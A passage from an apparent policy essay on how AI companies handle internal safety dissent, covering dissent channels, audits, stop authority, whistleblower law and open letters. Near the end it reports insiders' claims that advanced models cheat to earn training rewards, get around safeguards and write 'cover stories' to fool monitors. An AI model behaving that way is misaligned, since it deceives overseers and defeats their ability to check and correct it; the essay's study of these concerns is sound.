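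Appointed critics may still be better than none. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions than groups in which someone had to argue for a rival plan. The experiment included no real dissenters, so it does not contradict Nemeth's.

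*Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (Detert and Burris, 2007) surveyed 3,149 workers in a restaurant chain and then followed 223 shift managers for ten months. People spoke up more when their manager was open to ideas, largely because they felt it was safe. In the longer study, having an inspiring manager made no separate difference after controlling for how much people had spoken up before. This is relevant to charismatic founders, who can inspire employees without making it easier to tell them they are wrong.

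Managers' behavior had a modest effect, accounting for 6 percent of the variation in speaking up in the first study and 2 percent in the second. Detert and Burris also warn that announcing an open-door policy is different from welcoming criticism.

### How far the findings carry over

The student leaders could not fire anyone, and the murder and hiring exercises had a right answer that a team could reach by sharing facts. An engineer who objects to a launch is usually asking for a delay, which costs money, and it may be years before anyone learns whether the delay was necessary. A founder also has far more power than a student feels after writing five sentences about power. The experiments may well be right about the direction of the effect, but their percentages don't show how often an AI company misses a warning.

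Detert and Burris thought the effects they found might be smaller than in other industries because restaurant workers can take their skills to "the store down the street". AI researchers can also change employers easily, but those with valuable shares in their company have a good reason to stay and avoid trouble.

In *Speaking up to higher-ups*, Detert and Treviño (2010) studied a high-tech multinational, the closest match to a frontier lab. They did 89 interviews there, some in research and development units, and concluded that leaders from direct supervisors to senior managers influenced whether employees felt able to speak. A good team leader may therefore not be enough if the chief executive is known to dislike bad news.

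### Dissent channels

A dissent channel lets an employee send a disagreement past the managers who would normally deal with it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) looks at channels in US government agencies as possible models for AI. It distinguishes channels that only make leaders aware of a disagreement from those that have to resolve it.

Diplomats use the State Department's Dissent Channel to disagree with a foreign policy or propose an alternative. Their message reaches senior officials, but the policy stays in force while the officials consider the message, and they can leave the policy unchanged even if the message is well argued. That is reasonable for foreign policy, which elected leaders have the right to decide even when their experts disagree. It would be a poor way to handle a claim that a safety test is invalid, because the test's validity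 is a factual question that someone should investigate.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a process for such claims. An employee with a "differing professional opinion", perhaps about a possible safety failure at a nuclear plant, can submit it for review. A panel of three, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, examines the case. The employee can stay anonymous by having someone else speak for them, and can appeal if they find the panel's answer inadequate. As Hastings-Woodhouse describes it, the process does not stop the disputed work while the case is open.

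She reports that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using dissent channels, and that retaliation has occasionally happened even though most agencies forbid it. A surrogate helps only if the objection could have come from several people. When four engineers work on a filter, everyone can guess who complained about it. Anonymity is therefore likely to fail where the objector knows most, so protection from punishment matters more there.

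A panel also needs time to read documents and interview people, so it would do little for someone who finds a fault just before a launch. It would suit the two OpenAI employees who thought the company was monitoring its tests badly, since they raised the problem months before the Hugging Face intrusion.

For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a US government system called CRITIC, which sends urgent intelligence to the President and other top officials. In its first year, the time for such a message to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still practices with simulated messages that should arrive in under ten minutes. The system solves only the problem of delivery. Robbie Miller's email reached Uber's executives at once, but reportedly none of them replied.

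### Auditors and directors

Internal auditors check whether a company's rules and controls work, and they report to the board instead of to the managers responsible for those controls. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how auditors could examine the model, the systems around it (such as monitoring and access controls), and the company's decisions (such as who can override a safety review). They could interview staff and read incident records, so an engineer's complaint could reach the board as evidence that a control was failing.

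An audit would have been a good way to investigate the OpenAI employees' complaint. Auditors could have counted how many test runs the company monitored without deciding whether any model was dangerous. They would also have had a reason to report the number to the directors, even if executives preferred to talk about the release date.

But audits are slow. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a company audited once a year could launch three between audits. Auditors can do quicker reviews, but testing a model directly is expensive and delays releases, and the results soon go out of date. Checking how the company makes decisions is cheaper and causes less delay. In either case, work normally continues while the auditors investigate.

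The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assign responsibility for assessing their own risk management and to report the results to the board or a similar body, but it does not require an internal audit department. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that auditors may struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company run by its founder. At Meta or SpaceX, auditors would report to directors whom the founder can replace.

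A board safety committee like OpenAI's is a more direct route because directors can overrule executives, but a launch goes ahead unless the directors act in time.

Hastings-Woodhouse would reverse that default. In her plan for a government-run project, a supermajority of a board of technical experts would have to approve each major step, including training a model, using it internally and giving it access to new systems. If the directors were divided, the project would wait, whereas a divided vote on an ordinary committee leaves the executives' decision in place. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes two oversight bodies for models that a company uses internally. OpenAI later hired and then fired one of the paper's co-authors, Mikita Balesni.

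### A champion for stopping

The management researcher Isabelle Royer proposed an "exit champion" as a counterpart to the project champion in *Why Bad Projects Are So Hard to Kill*, a 2003 article in Harvard Business Review. An exit champion looks for hard evidence that a project is failing and, if they find it, argues for ending it. In an AI company, this person could collect objections from people who would not confront the chief executive themselves.

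Nemeth's experiments suggest that colleagues may discount arguments from someone assigned to oppose a project, even if that person believes them. The Catholic Church appointed a devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood from 1587 until it abolished the traditional position in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it heard from the writer Christopher Hitchens. He had already called her a fraud, so his opposition was clearly sincere, but the Church decided that his argument was irrelevant.

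A company could avoid some of this problem by asking the exit champion to investigate whether the project should continue, leaving them free to conclude that it should. A recommendation to stop would then carry more weight, especially from someone who had approved other projects. The exit champion would still have no power to stop a project and would have to persuade a decision-maker, who should be given a deadline to reply.

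### What AI companies promise

Stelling and colleagues checked how many of these arrangements appear in the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. They used 65 weighted criteria, taken mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from zero, for no mention, to 100 percent. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

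Five companies' scores on the criteria closest to safety dissent were:

| Company | Speaking up | Challenging managers | Internal audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 90% | 50% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Microsoft | 75% | 10% or less | 50% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 75% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% or less |
| OpenAI | 25% | 50% | 0% | 90% |

Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored highest on the speaking-up criterion because their promises included anonymous reporting. OpenAI mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise to protect people from retaliation. Most of the seven companies not in the table scored 10 percent or less on this criterion.

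Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, but seven scored 10 percent or less for giving anyone a role in challenging managers' decisions. The scores are based on what the companies have put in writing.

xAI got 75 percent for speaking up, mainly for promising to protect whistleblowers, but Devin Kim alleges that it fired him days before he was due to present his safety findings. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI had also promised to publish test results and then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. G42's high scores also call for some caution, because the researchers' own organization, SaferAI, had helped write its framework.

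### Three days before a release

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Thursday. On Monday, an engineer discovers that the safety tests used an old version of the filter meant to block requests for help with hacking. Repeating the tests would take a week and delay the launch. She does not know whether the new filter is worse, but her objection is serious because she can say exactly what is missing and what result would satisfy her.

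In a company with an advisory review, she writes to the safety group on Monday afternoon. The group meets on Wednesday and recommends a delay. The executive in charge asks how likely it is that the new filter is worse, and she cannot say, because she would need to run the tests to find out. He weighs the definite downside of a delay against an unknown risk and releases the model. If the group had not met until Friday, the launch would have gone ahead without anyone having to overrule her.

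Her chances would improve if the company required the group to meet before the launch, pass on her objection in her own words and get a written reply from the executive. At Google, by contrast, the reviewers' recommendation to block Bard reportedly disappeared from the risk evaluation before senior leaders approved the launch. An executive who has to sign a reply may hesitate to write that the company did not test the filter it is about to release, though he can still do so.

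Now suppose the reviewers have stop authority. They put the release on hold on Monday afternoon, and it can't go ahead on Thursday unless someone lifts the hold. The executive has to give them reasons to lift it. They might all agree to run the most important tests first and release the model on Friday if it passes, a compromise he had no reason to offer under the advisory system.

The hold works only if the reviewers are willing to be blamed for a missed launch. If the executive sets their pay, they may decide that the old tests were good enough. NASA's accident investigators wanted an independent technical authority for the same reason. A hold can also fail later if the person who reviews it asks the engineer to prove that the new filter is dangerous, because she then has the same burden of proof she had before the hold.

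Under a safety-case rule, the engineer only has to show that a claim in the team's safety case lacks support. The team claims that the filter blocks nearly all dangerous requests, and its evidence is the test. Once she shows that the test used a different filter, the approval lapses until the team repeats the test or gives a convincing reason why the old result still applies. She doesn't have to predict any harm, and nobody has to decide whether she is being too cautious.

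This rule could also prevent the problem, because a team will probably check the versions earlier if it knows a mismatch will make it miss the launch date. But someone still has to judge the argument, and a tired or ambitious approver might accept a sentence saying the two filters are nearly the same.

A safety case would help much less if the engineer had only a strong feeling that something was wrong with the model. She could not point to a faulty claim, and the case might look complete. A short hold would help her more by giving her time to look for the cause.

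### The price of false alarms

Most objections of this kind will probably turn out to be false alarms. If, to use invented numbers, one in twenty revealed a serious flaw and each hold delayed a launch by four days, twenty holds would cause 80 days of delay, 76 of them for false alarms.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the holds prevent. If the extra tests find a real flaw only half the time, one hold in forty prevents harm. The holds are then worthwhile if that harm would be more than forty times as costly as one delay. If a delay costs $5 million, the harm would have to exceed $200 million. A bad joke from a chatbot would cause far less harm than that, but help with a major cyberattack could easily cause more. Executives are likely to underestimate that harm because other people suffer much of it, while their company pays for the delay.

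Companies can lose less time to false alarms by making most holds short. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any technical employee should be able to halt a training run immediately, but that longer pauses should need approval from increasingly senior people. The staff who asked for the pause might have to justify it in writing within an hour. If the threat looked credible, the board and a senior government official would hear about it within several more hours. In the invented example, if fifteen of the nineteen false alarms ended within a day and four lasted the full four days, the wasted time would fall from 76 days to at most 31.

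Quick decisions are risky too, because the one real flaw among twenty objections may look like a false alarm for the first hour. A company should therefore record the holds it lifts early and check later whether any of the objections were right. It must also avoid punishing honest mistakes. An engineer who is punished for a false alarm will wait until she is certain before objecting again, and so will everyone who saw it happen.

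### Do vetoes bring paralysis?

Chief executives have reason to fear vetoes. If ten people can each block a release forever without explaining themselves, the most cautious or most stubborn of them will control the company. Someone could also use a safety rule to sabotage a project or win a quarrel. To guard against sabotage, Hastings-Woodhouse offers an alternative in which employees could only request a pause and a safety team would have to review the request quickly. But she thinks immediate authority to pause is safer if people might have very little time to act on a dangerous model.

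A temporary power to stop work is different from a permanent veto. Toyota lets anyone on its production line pull a cord to stop the line when they suspect a quality or safety problem, and this has not paralyzed the company. Construction and manufacturing companies commonly let workers stop a job they think is dangerous. Those workers can often see the fault and fix it the same day, whereas an AI company may need weeks to understand why a model behaved strangely. Still, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work twice in 2026, each time for about two weeks or less, and then resumed.

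The fear of paralysis is more justified for strict safety cases. Hastings-Woodhouse herself thinks developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can make a watertight case for their safety, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. But her plan is for a single government project without rival American companies. A private lab that followed the same rule could stop for a year while its competitors continued. Anthropic described this situation when it gave up its promise to pause. OpenAI, too, treats a full safety case for training as a goal rather than a condition.

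A company could apply the rule less strictly by deciding, before it reviews a particular model, how much risk it will accept. Nuclear regulators, for example, require a reactor's designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet calculate the risk of an AI model that precisely, but a company could at least describe the harm it refuses to risk and the evidence it would accept. Without such a limit, an executive can call any safety case good enough, and an objector can always ask for another test. All twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored below 25 percent on defining the risk they would tolerate.

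## Outside the company: whistleblower law, open letters and the press

An employee who cannot resolve a safety concern inside an AI company can still report it to a government agency, sign a public letter or talk to a reporter. The law is most likely to protect a report to an agency, but in most of the United States it does so only if the employee is reporting a violation of the law. Many dangerous decisions break only a company's own rules. Nobody has suggested that Google broke the law by releasing Bard against two reviewers' advice, or that OpenAI would have broken it by skipping its own safety board.

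### Dangerous but legal

The United States has no single whistleblower law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. Employees of private companies are mostly protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and these generally don't cover AI safety warnings.

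Most American employers can fire people for almost any reason, so if the law does not protect an employee's objection, she could prove that the company fired her for making it and still lose. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and her former colleagues probably cannot either.

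### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. The statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives the strongest protection to a "covered employee", someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester would probably qualify, but a product engineer who noticed the same fault might not.

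A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety only if it results from a catastrophic risk. This is a risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists but does not need proof.

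That threshold excludes a lot. The harm Meta's safety staff expected from sexualized companions was serious but not a catastrophe of this kind. The same is probably true of the fired OpenAI executive's concerns about children.

SB 53 also makes some breaches of company safety policy illegal. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If it doesn't, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. An employee who sees such a company skip a test that its framework requires can therefore report a legal violation, even if the danger is small. Employees outside safety jobs can report it too, under California's general whistleblower law.

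A company can limit this risk by promising less. It may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Vague promises are also hard to break, such as OpenAI's promise to assess internally deployed models "in some cases".

SB 53 requires these large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers and violations internally. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter, except that any officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. Monthly updates would be better than the silence that reportedly followed Robbie Miller's email at Uber, but a quarterly summary could reach the directors long after a launch.

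If the company punishes a covered employee for reporting a concern, SB 53 makes the employee's case easier to win than an ordinary employment case. The employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then needs "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can order temporary relief, after considering whether the company's action would frighten other employees into silence. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for providing no compensatory or punitive damages and predicts expensive disputes over who qualifies.

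SB 53 protects employees only when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who has the power to investigate. It does not protect warnings to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR, even if the same warning to the attorney general would qualify. Tomek Korbak said OpenAI fired him for how he had communicated with METR.

Lawmakers narrowed the bill before they passed it. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the "removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Opponents had strongly objected to the early whistleblower provisions, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The news outlet asked the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, to say who had been involved in the late changes, but his office said it could not answer.

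### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's general labor law is broader than California's, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, because it includes contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific risk to public health or safety even when nobody has broken the law. Including contractors matters because AI companies often hire them for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

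The European Union's whistleblower directive covers many kinds of work, and since August 2, 2026 it has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office had opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it.

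The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets whistleblowers report to the EU AI Office in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, all anonymously. The office should confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and describe any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to the legal journal eucrim. These deadlines are reasonable for an investigation, but a company could release a new model before the first substantive answer arrives.

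Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It doesn't require that the danger threaten a minimum number of deaths.

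Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Anyone who won would get their job back and twice their lost pay. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration first, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not take them away.

The bill had not moved past its first committee by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. But the Senate failed, in a 50–46 vote, to bring its version of the defense bill to the floor. POGO (2026), a government watchdog group, reported in September that senators might negotiate with the House using only their committee's text. In that case, the negotiators would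 probably have to add the whistleblower protections themselves.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well any of these laws work, because the reports are confidential. California exempts the reports from its public records law, but from January 1, 2027 its attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary. Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI is unlikely to be a good test of SB 53, since the company fired him in September 2025, before the law took effect.

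### A contractor with a warning

Suppose a contractor is testing an unreleased model for a large AI company. She finds that the monitoring system skips many of the runs where the model can use tools. Her contact at the company agrees but says the schedule leaves no time to fix it. She wants to tell a government agency but is afraid of losing the contract.

| Where she works | Does the law cover contractors? | Would her warning qualify? |
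|---|---|---|
| California | No | It could if she were an employee, either as a catastrophic risk or as a breach of the company's framework. |
| New York | Yes | Probably, if she reasonably believes the danger to the public is substantial and specific. |
| European Union | Yes | Only if she can connect the poor monitoring to a breach of the AI Act. |
| Anywhere in the US, if the federal bill passed | Yes | Probably, if the danger is substantial and specific and the company did not respond properly. |

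In California, where many of the leading companies are based, she would have the weakest protection. She might persuade a court that the company was legally her employer, whatever her contract called her, but she would have to make her report before knowing whether the court would agree. A full-time safety tester who sent the attorney general the same report would benefit from SB 53's burden of proof.

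European protection also requires that EU law govern her contract, according to AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers. A contractor in San Francisco could send the AI Office an anonymous report but could not count on European law to protect her if the company identified her and ended her contract. Even in Paris, she might struggle to show that the AI Act requires the missing monitoring for a model the company has not offered in Europe.

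She would also have to be specific. If she said only that "the monitoring is inadequate", a lawyer for the company would ask what danger that creates and for whom, even if she were right. She would do much better to record which runs nobody monitored, what tools the model had and what it could have done with them. The two OpenAI employees whose emails raised the same problem in 2026 would have faced this difficulty before the Hugging Face intrusion, which anyone could afterwards cite as an example.

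Securities law might offer another route. AIWI says some US employees may qualify for protection through the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has its own procedure. A company that sells shares to the public must not mislead investors about serious risks, and Anthropic had gone public by late November 2026. But the contractor would then have to show that the company had misled investors, when her real concern is the model.

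These laws could help her recover money or work, and an agency might eventually investigate, but none of them would stop the tests, and the company could keep running the model while she waited.

### Two open letters

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal, and that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking.

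They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. A company would not ban criticism about risks or punish it by taking away money that people had already earned.
2. It would create an anonymous way to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise.
3. It would let current and former employees discuss these concerns openly, provided they protected trade secrets.
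4. It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other ways of raising the problem had failed.

Parts of the letter's first two proposals have since appeared in company policies and in law. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns, and California requires an anonymous channel, but only for reports to the company itself. It is unclear how much of this the signers caused. OpenAI had begun releasing former employees from its exit terms before the signers published the letter, after a reporter obtained the documents.

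The fourth principle has made the least progress. SB 53 and the federal bill do not protect disclosures to the public. The EU directive sometimes does, for example when the authorities have not acted in time or the danger is imminent. Companies understandably object that the employee would decide whether the other routes had failed. But without some version of this principle, a company and a slow regulator can keep a warning private indefinitely.

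The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had about a hundred times as many signers as the first. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 when it appeared on July 28, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. All of them worked at companies building frontier models. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research in case that became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to stop immediately.

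Dario Amodei signed the 2026 letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Many of the 2026 signers had their employers' support, unlike the signers of the 2024 letter, who were confronting their employers. The number of 2026 signers is good evidence that worry about the pace of AI was common inside these companies, but a signature does not show whether the signer disagreed with a decision by their own managers.

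The letter's influence is also hard to measure because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion only a week earlier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman called the intrusion the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that he later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". He might have said so without the letter, but its signers gave companies a word and a proposal they could all support.

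The signers had less success with the government they were addressing. On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause, saying China would not join it, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This is a serious objection to a pause by American companies alone, but a weaker one to the letter, whose signers wanted an international effort partly because no country would want to slow down by itself.

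### What two dozen insiders told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on November 24, described disagreements that neither letter had revealed. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies said many employees no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models entirely.

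The sources gave technical reasons. Companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by getting around safeguards. Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but the sources said some of the most advanced models hid this reasoning or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared executives would put profits first.

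OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage and had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security. Its spokesperson also said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." That is a good answer to one idea under debate, reserving the best models for the companies' own use.

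Keeping models internal would also leave the public with less information. SB 53 requires a company to publish a report on a new frontier model when it makes the model available to others. If the company only uses the model itself, it has to send summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments to the state, and those stay confidential. Employees and contractors might then be almost the only people who could tell outsiders that something was wrong.

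It is too early to know whether the article changed any decision about a model. Earlier reporting got quicker results when journalists obtained documents. OpenAI dropped its threat to former employees' equity within a week of the first report, and Meta deleted its rule on romantic chats with children after Reuters asked about it. Both companies could fix the problem by deleting some text, which is much easier than making a powerful model safe. The documents also made it hard for them to deny what they had done.

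### The case against leaks

Readers cannot check anonymous sources. The reporter knows who they are and can ask how they know something, but the public has to trust that she did. Two dozen sources also may not be independent, since many of them could have heard the same claim in the same meeting. The article is therefore better evidence that fear was widespread than that any particular model was uncontrollable. The fear still matters, because these people had seen more than almost anyone else.

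A detailed leak would be easier to check but could do more damage. An account of how a model evaded its monitors might help people misuse it, and a description of how a company speeds up its research might help a reckless competitor catch up. SB 53 addresses this by sending reports to officials, who have to consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing them on. As a result, the public may learn nothing beyond the annual summary. For most technical faults, that seems acceptable if the officials understand the report and act on it, though neither is certain.

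Leaders who fear leaks may also tell their staff less. Anthropic has already restricted access to its unredacted risk reports to protect sensitive information. Companies might also share less with governments. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, a law firm's alert, warns that AI contractors could hesitate to show the Pentagon unfinished models if broad reporting rules applied. The rules are only proposed, so this prediction is untested, and lawyers who advise companies on such rules have reason to emphasize the burden.

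Confidential reporting should give companies less reason to restrict information than leaks to the press do. An employee who trusts the attorney general or a director to act has less need to go to a reporter, and the company's secrets stay fairly safe. A company that restricts information anyway creates a safety risk, because fewer people can then compare what different teams are doing.
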